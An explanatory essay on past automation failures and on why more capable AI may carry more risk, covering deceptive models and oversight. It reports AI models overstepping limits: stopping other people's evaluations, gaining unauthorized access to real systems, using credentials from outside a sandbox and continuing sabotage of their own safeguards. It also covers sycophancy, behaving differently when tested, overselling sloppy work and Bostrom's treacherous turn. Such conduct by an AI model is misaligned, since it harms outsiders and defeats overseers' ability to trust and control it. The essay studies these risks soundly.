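According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the program learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare center. Staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, but not enough to produce a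 high score by itself. The data protection authority called this discriminatory. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after finding that it no longer helped to predict errors.

A high score from the program could delay a payment or lead to a request for documents, but the program could not declare anyone a fraudster. An employee then assessed the case without being able to see which indicators had produced the score, and so couldn't tell whether it reflected a real irregularity or was partly due to the applicant's nationality.

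Families suffered much more than a delay once the tax authority suspected them. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes tens of thousands of parents whom the tax office wrongly accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019. It ordered parents to repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that penalties raised one couple's debt from €30,000 to €170,000 and that the authorities took their two daughters into care. Dutch News has given two figures for children removed from affected families, over 1,600 and 3,104, but neither shows how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

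By the end of 2025, the government had recognized 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims and awarded them about €40,400 each on average, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). That comes to almost €1.8 billion. The number of victims is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of these parents were not really victims. The tax authority's records showed that it had sent many of them a warning letter before it stopped their benefits. The responsible minister rejected NRC's conclusion in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), because the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parents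 replied. If NRC is right, the number of victims is still above 20,000.

The program probably did not select most of the recognized victims. If staff checked 100 high-scoring applications a month, they checked about 7,200 from 2013 through 2018, a sixth of the number of victims. The tax authority also said that in principle it checked every application that scored above 0.8, which may have raised the total. But the false accusations began years before the program did. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), mainly blames people and laws. Parliament passed laws that treated small mistakes as fraud, budget rules rewarded agencies for finding more fraud, and the administrative courts ignored devastating results they knew about. The inquiry also found that unsubstantiated risk scores made the damage worse.

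Several checks were therefore missing, and the most important was probably a court willing to consider whether a repayment was proportionate to the mistake. With such a court, a biased score would still have been unfair, but most families would have faced some extra paperwork rather than losing their homes. The inquiry warned that the same thing could happen again. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended temporarily halting data-driven profiling in fraud enforcement until safeguards exist, NL Times reported.

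### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. Welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. People who could not prove that they had reported correctly received a demand for repayment.

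Suppose someone earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The program averages the yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it wrongly flags A$13,000 as hidden income during the months on benefits. Many welfare recipients have irregular work, so the method was especially likely to be wrong about the people it covered.

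By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. If an officer could properly check five cases a day, that volume would have required 800 officers. The scheme left the checking to recipients, some of whom had to find evidence of their earnings from five years earlier. Staff were supposed to exclude or help people with known vulnerabilities, but the vulnerability markers on people's files often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

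Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims. About 450,000 people joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*. People took out loans and emptied their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

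Lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing that proposal. It found that in 2017 a second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it ran for more than two further years. The Ombudsman's oversight of Robodebt depended on what officials chose to disclose. A review tribunal reached its own view of the law and decided against averaging, but its decisions did not stop the scheme either.

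### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces both crashes to a chain of errors in which MCAS was central.

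Each plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down even though the plane was flying normally. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and four times in about six minutes on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

The simplest missing check was to compare the two sensors. The MAX had a warning for pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing knew this but kept delivering planes. Boeing also relied on pilots to correct a malfunction, although most didn't know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot responds to such a problem within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

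Pilots could stop the MCAS software if they knew what it was doing. The day before the Lion Air crash, it malfunctioned on the same plane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to turn off, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew flew without that information.

### What such cases show about AI

In all three cases, a somewhat better program in the same role would have done less harm. Software that compared two sensors would have been less likely to act on a false reading, and a program that used actual fortnightly earnings would have raised far fewer false debts. So a more capable program can do less harm if its authority stays the same. But reliability had little to do with how much authority these programs got. The government expected Robodebt to recover money, and Boeing wanted to avoid expensive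 pilot training and delays.

Unlike the older software, a language model could read a recipient's payslips and notice that the work was irregular. But it might also make a different mistake in each case. Averaging wronged everyone in the same way, so hundreds of thousands of debts were cancelled together after the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. Lawyers would find it much harder to challenge errors that have no common cause.

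### When people stop checking

Companies usually reply that a person checks what the AI produces. The value of this depends on how often the person actually looks, and people look less as a system improves. If r is the share of outputs that are correct and c is the share that someone checks, then:

uncaught errors = (1 − r) × (1 − c)

| Reliability | Share checked | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|
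| 80% | 90% | 2% |
| 95% | 40% | 3% |
| 99.5% | 5% | about 0.5% |

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that checkers catch every error in the outputs they review. The middling system makes a quarter as many errors as the weak one, but people leave six times as many of its outputs unchecked, so more errors get through. To keep uncaught errors at 2 percent, they would have to check 60 percent of its outputs instead of 40. The best system makes so few errors that checking its outputs makes little difference.

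With these figures for reliability and checking, the peak in the middle appears only if checkers catch more than about 94 percent of the errors they look at. If they catch only 80 percent, the results become 5.6, 3.4 and about 0.5 percent, and the weakest system is the worst. A catch rate above 94 percent is realistic for broken web links but probably not for subtle mistakes in contracts. In practice, though, few organizations would use a system that is wrong a fifth of the time for anything important, which also limits the harm from weak systems.

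The table also shows rates rather than totals. Out of 10,000 outputs, the middling system leaves 300 uncaught errors and the best one about 48. If the best system's reliability led people to use it ten times as much, its uncaught errors would rise to 475.

### Evidence that people rely too much on automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong, and their skills fade without practice. The operator is therefore poorly prepared for the hardest situations, and the most reliable systems may require the most operator training. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and reported no new experiment.

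In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation in a meta-analysis. As machines took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse and understood less of what was happening. These losses were most likely once the machine moved from analyzing information to recommending or choosing an action. This supports Bainbridge, but it doesn't directly test the checking model because the analysis compared how much of the task was automated, not how reliable the machine was.

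Fabrizio Dell'Acqua came closer in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications with help from an AI system whose quality Dell'Acqua varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on each application, and were more likely to simply accept the recommendation. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. The result matches the rise between the first two rows of the table, but the experiment covered only one task and doesn't show how much better the AI would have had to be before carelessness stopped mattering.

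People also follow wrong advice from language models. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments, published in 2026, in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that had tempting wrong answers. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In one experiment, people who got correct advice were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and those who got wrong advice were 15 points less accurate.

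If those effects stayed the same at every level of reliability, an assistant that was right more than 37.5 percent of the time would raise people's average score. A manager who looked only at the average might not notice that people were now wrongly answering some questions they could have got right on their own.

A 2025 survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers suggests why checking declines. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its answers, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure the workers' performance. There is also some evidence that skills fade. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found at least one growth in the colon in 28.4 percent of examinations before the clinics introduced AI to detect growths,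 and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

Together, these studies are good evidence that people check too little when a system is usually right. None of them tested one task with systems ranging from poor to almost perfect, so the full curve, with its peak in the middle, is plausible but has not been measured.

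### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Cars come closest to testing that curve outside the laboratory. Partial driver assistance steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so its developer has to make it good enough to drive safely without one.

In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to react. In an earlier study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave a small group of volunteers cars to drive for a month. Once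 those whose cars had assisted steering got used to it, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as they had been at the start.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported 91 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, across 127 million miles through September 2025. A peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles found an 85 percent reduction, with a wide margin of error (39 to 99 percent) because such crashes are rare. Waymo employees took part in that analysis, but it relied on crash reports that the company must file with the regulator.

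These figures fit the model, but they do not prove that partial automation is more dangerous than either alternative. The regulator does not know how many miles people drive with assistance switched on, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate. The insurance institute's 2024 analysis found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, which is different from finding that it caused more. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and employs staff to help them remotely.

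A system without a person to check it has to be very reliable in unusual situations as well as on average. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its driverless taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

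### GPT-4o and emotional reliance

People who use a chatbot for comfort or personal advice often have nobody checking its answers, and may not want anyone to. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised absurd business plans and a user who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

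OpenAI said it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well in standard tests. Users in a trial also liked it, but their approval failed as a check because it couldn't reveal a fault they enjoyed. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

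The withdrawn update lasted only days, and the most serious accusations are about GPT-4o more generally. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. He died two weeks before the update was released. More families sued in November. OpenAI denies responsibility, and it is hard to tell from such cases what would have happened without the chatbot.

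Even a rare effect matters when a system has many users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been unwell or lonely anyway, so these are estimates of how many people are at risk, not how many were harmed. A four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

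Later models improved, but not simply because they were more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophantic answers in its tests from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. But in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted only 50 percent of the time. An October update raised this to 97 percent after OpenAI worked with mental health specialists on that problem. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model may do worse in a conversation that lasts for months.

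Many users preferred GPT-4o to its improved replacement, GPT-5. They protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Myra Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference in experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but they trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. A more capable model could be better at flattery if its developer rewards it for pleasing people.

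### Whether these harms are bounded and reversible

Someone who thinks later systems deserve the most concern can accept all of this and reply that none of these harms threatened humanity. Each had a natural limit, such as the number of welfare recipients in Australia or passengers on a plane. Each also ended when people intervened, whereas nobody could undo human extinction. The US regulator grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, Australia repaid what it had collected through averaging, and OpenAI replaced its update.

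The reply is correct about the worst cases, but these harms are less reversible for the victims than for society. Australia could repay the money but could not bring back the people who had died. Of 722 Dutch families who had asked for help after their children were taken away, 30 had won extended visiting rights by early 2024, and in 23 cases the children were back home. These harms are also not small by the standards researchers apply to future AI. On the scale Saeri and colleagues used, 346 deaths would count as "severe", although several hundred thousand deaths would fall in the same category.

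How quickly a harm ends also depends on how soon someone with the power to stop it notices. OpenAI took three days to start undoing a fault that users were mocking in public. Robodebt continued for more than four years, and the false accusations in the Netherlands for about 15, because the people who noticed were poor or frightened and officials did not believe them.

The limits came from the roles people gave these systems, but people can also give weak software a role without such limits. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system was far less capable than a modern chatbot, but it could have started a nuclear war if the government had connected it directly to its missiles.

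## Why a better-behaved system can carry more risk

When a program gets better at a fixed task, it usually does less harm. People who see this repeatedly may conclude that smarter AI is safer. Bostrom argues in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that this conclusion could hold for years and then fail disastrously.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

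Bostrom's story starts with AI systems that drive trucks and fly military drones. Now and then a truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgment. Some people call for regulation, others for smarter systems. The smarter systems do have fewer accidents, so the public concludes from real data that intelligence makes AI safe. By then the people who warned of catastrophe have been wrong repeatedly, and large industries and many scientific careers depend on further progress.

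Bostrom imagines researchers who are close to building a machine with general intelligence. They keep it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. After a last round of excellent results they let it out, and it starts to reshape the world to suit its own aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn and concludes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak system with the wrong aims has a reason to cooperate, because people can still switch it off, but a system strong enough to prevent that no longer has this reason.

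The turn can happen without the AI planning from the start to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, which delights the sponsor. Eventually it becomes capable enough to achieve the same goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

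The argument that a better-behaved system can carry more risk depends on several assumptions. The system's aims must differ from what its developers intended, and it must pursue them consistently. It must recognize when acting on them would succeed, which in practice often means telling a test from real use. Its developers must fail to discover the aims by other means, such as examining its internal workings. It must also have, or be able to get, enough access to do damage that nobody can stop. If one of these assumptions is false, people will probably get a warning first. The accident record can't be used to check the assumptions, because it measures how well systems do the jobs people gave them and provides little evidence of what a much stronger system would do with other options.

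### The mountain guide

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 without assuming hidden aims. It wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, that the model was its best-aligned by a significant margin but probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explains this with a comparison to mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and go with them to more remote places. The card gives three reasons why the same applies to AI. First, a more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad aim or badly misunderstands a request. Second, its methods are often less intuitive, so a user who glances at its work is less likely to notice a problem. Third, it can do useful work with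 more autonomy and broader access, which tempts people to supervise it less.

Anthropic saw this in its own use of Mythos Preview. Staff gave the model broader access than earlier models and checked on it less often because it was so reliable. They recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. It stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful.

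These early versions still looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, on every test that isolated propensities. Anyone who ranked the two by propensity alone would have wrongly rated the early versions as less risky. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let employees use them, partly because its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers.

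A seasoned guide is safer than a novice on the same easy route, so a company can reduce the risk by giving a better model only the old model's tasks and permissions. Most of the added danger in the second and third reasons comes from how people choose to use the model. The first reason is more directly about capability, although the model's access still limits the damage it can do. Anthropic accordingly urged outside users not to deploy Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. But customers buy a stronger model mainly to do harder work, so few are likely to limit it to the old model's tasks.

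### Rate against severity

The chance of a harmful act is only one factor in expected harm, so a model can misbehave less often and still do more damage.

Suppose an assistant commits one harmful act per 1,000 tasks, with an average loss of $100. The expected loss is $0.10 per task. Its successor commits one per 10,000 tasks, but people trust it with more important work, so the average loss is $5,000. The expected loss per task is now $0.50, five times as high. If people also give the successor three times as many tasks, the total expected loss is 15 times as high.

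For the total risk to fall, the rate must drop by a larger factor than severity and use together rise:

drop in rate > rise in severity × rise in use

In the example, the rate dropped by a factor of 10 while severity and use together rose by a factor of 150. To do no more harm per task than the old assistant, the new one could misbehave no more than once in 50,000 tasks. Such a low rate is also much harder to confirm. Testers need about 3,000 tasks without a single harmful act to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 150,000 to be as confident that it is below one in 50,000.

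Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits the chance of harm into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Better training makes attempts rarer, but greater capability makes the remaining ones more likely to succeed unless the defenses improve too. If attempts become a tenth as common but ten times as likely to succeed, the number of successful attempts stays the same.

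### How measured misbehavior has changed

By April 2026, Anthropic's models behaved much better than their predecessors by most measures. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8 percent from 25 percent two generations earlier. That is about a 31-fold drop, so the risk from such actions fell unless their severity and the models' use together grew by more than that. Nobody has published figures for that growth, but a 31-fold increase would not be absurd for models that went from short coding jobs to tasks that would take a specialist days.

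Other scores also improved. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary, gives Mythos Preview a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behavior on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Deception-related behaviors fell by more than half from Opus 4.6. But when outside evaluators started the model partway through a record in which it had already sabotaged its own safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

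After that, progress was uneven. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures and similar to Mythos Preview. In June, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, according to its system card. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result concerns misuse more than misalignment, but it shows a newer model can be worse in some ways.

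Mythos 5.2, released in November, did far better than Mythos 5 on one important test. Help Net Security reported that when Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. The results show that Mythos 5 had a serious weakness even though its general alignment scores were close to the best so far.

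Meanwhile, capability and use were probably growing. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price and faster output, and said that the model had helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These migrations correspond to the harder climbs in the mountain-guide comparison, and the lower price will probably lead to more such work.

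### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to low. Anthropic later said it raised the rating because it had become less certain after learning how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

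Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations. In all of these tests, as in OpenAI's Hugging Face breach in July, the harm occurred without any member of the public using the model.

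Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents, a rate of about one in 120 million, while the rate in the British test was nine in 43, or 21 percent. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, so most of its transcripts probably gave the model little chance to do anything similar. The British test covered one demanding challenge with a live connection. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary use, and a developer that reports only a rate like Anthropic's can make almost any failure look negligible.

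Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but the incidents showed that they could hurt outsiders once a model had the necessary access. That is a good reason to raise a rating even if the faults hadn't become more common.

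"Very low" and "low" have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell how much the estimate rose. Much of the August report's case rests on judgments about what could have escaped notice. In the report, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the lesser faults that remain. It also acknowledges that the models' covert abilities and awareness of tests may be greater than it believes.

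Outside scrutiny of the rating has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say Anthropic required no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low, but complained that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides such ratings largely by feel.

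### Better advice that is no safer

A model can also do harm without acting, if people follow its advice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages written in the voice of people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice, such as refugees without papers and migrant workers who cannot leave their employers. The messages only hint at these constraints. In one, a Pakistani child in hereditary debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, and models suggested communicating clearly with his father and practicing mindfulness.

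HearsayBench used an AI judge to score 15 models from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the person could follow the advice and whether doing so would be safe. It calls the first of these "Capability", after the economist Amartya Sen's term for what people are really able to do. "Feasibility" is a clearer name here because the score does not measure how powerful a model is.

| Model | Feasibility | Safety |
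|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.92 | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.63 | 2.86 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.11 | 3.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.75 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.17 | 3.08 |

The newer Claude model's advice was much more feasible than the older one's but slightly less safe. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most feasible advice, but it was hardly safer than Kimi K2.6's. Advice from OpenAI's models became safer over time, mainly because it was less likely to lead to injury, arrest or death. The risk of social harm, such as punishment by a family or employer, fell much less.

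Across all 15 models, safety seems to rise with general strength at first and then level off. The four weakest models averaged about 2.0 for safety, and the other 11 about 2.8. But tone kept improving, and the gap between how caring the advice sounded and how safe it was grew from 0.18 points for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the weakest models, to 1.68 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

If people are more willing to follow advice that sounds caring, harm can rise even when the advice is no more dangerous. Suppose one in ten pieces of advice from each of two models is dangerous. If users act on 30 percent of the advice from a clumsy model and 60 percent from a warmer one, the warmer model does twice as much harm. HearsayBench did not test whether users behave this way. It also used only English messages, and its main judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was one of the models it scored. Local residents checked half of the scenarios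 and agreed well with the judge on a sample of answers.

### Consistent and erratic failures

Bostrom's story needs a system that pursues the wrong aim consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail in that way or simply behave erratically. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into two parts:

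error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the erratic part, as when its answer changes with each attempt. Hägele and colleagues calculated the share of the total error that came from variance, which ranges from 0 if the errors are entirely consistent to 1 if they are entirely erratic.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors were. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

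In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a target. As the models got larger, they learned the right target faster than they learned to keep a steady course toward it. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Mythos 5's behavior in the British test fits this, since it stayed within scope in 34 of 43 runs. Anthropic also concluded that even the worst incidents with Mythos Preview were misguided attempts to finish a task, with no sign of a hidden goal.

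The results are consistent with stronger models making fewer erratic errors in total, even if a larger share of their errors is erratic. Suppose a small model has 40 units of error, 20 of them erratic, and a larger model has 10, 8 of them erratic. The erratic share rises from 50 to 80 percent, but erratic error falls from 20 units to 8 and consistent error falls from 20 to 2. The remaining 2 units of consistent error could still matter most if they included a dangerous aim.

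Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers, so they couldn't measure the pursuit of hidden goals. They also warn that if developers train a model toward the wrong target, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as the model grows more capable, because greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. The AI with the electrodes has this fault. Erratic systems are not safe either. Averaging many answers to a question removes much of the variance, but this doesn't work for irreversible actions.

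### How much good behavior in tests proves

Good test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In April, Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. Anthropic thought this was low enough to trust its overall assessment of the model. It later reported a narrower measure, which counts only transcripts where the suspicion seemed to influence what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figures as 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

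Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at its normal rate otherwise. If it suspects 43 percent of tests, its real rate of misbehavior is about 1.75 times the measured one. That would not cancel a fall from 39 percent to 3. But when the British AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. If it behaved perfectly in all of those, the real rate would be 25 times the measured one. This is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. The real rate therefore depends on how suspicion affects behavior as well as how often it occurs. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic has said little about that effect.

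A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation isn't real. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described the situation as a simulation, so a model that treated it as one may have been more likely to carry out the real intrusions.

Some readers doubt that the published assessments could reveal a deceptive model. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* asks whether the system card for Claude Opus 4 would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and its developer had wrongly believed the safety checks. *mkatavic's Shortform* raises the same doubt about the Mythos Preview card. Lower misalignment scores could mean that a model is better aligned or that it is better at hiding its misalignment.

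A good test result is less reassuring the more often a deceptive model would also get one. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is deceptive, and a well-aligned model passes the tests 95 percent of the time. If a deceptive model would hide well enough to pass the same tests 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of deception only to about 4.7 percent. If it would hide poorly and pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6 percent.

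Anthropic argues that its models up to Opus 4.6 were not good enough at hiding bad aims to get through months of heavy use without users seeing warning signs. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, treats current assessments as less than critical because models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That reassurance weakens with each stronger model.

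There is still a good case that much of the improvement is real. Anthropic's evidence includes records of ordinary work and the models' internal activity as well as test scores. Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported, and customers can check this themselves. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, although the institute cautions that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when prompted.

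The remaining faults are easier to see in difficult work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, particularly on long tasks whose results are hard to check. It concedes that using AI mainly for such tasks makes the faults more visible. People are also giving AI more of this work, so an average over easy tasks may overstate how much behavior has improved.

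*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* expresses optimism about faults that developers can detect and train away, but finds little evidence on whether alignment will prove much harder than fixing those faults. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Jan Leike says that "we're still doing alignment 'on easy mode'" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, expects many current methods to stop working once models are superhuman.

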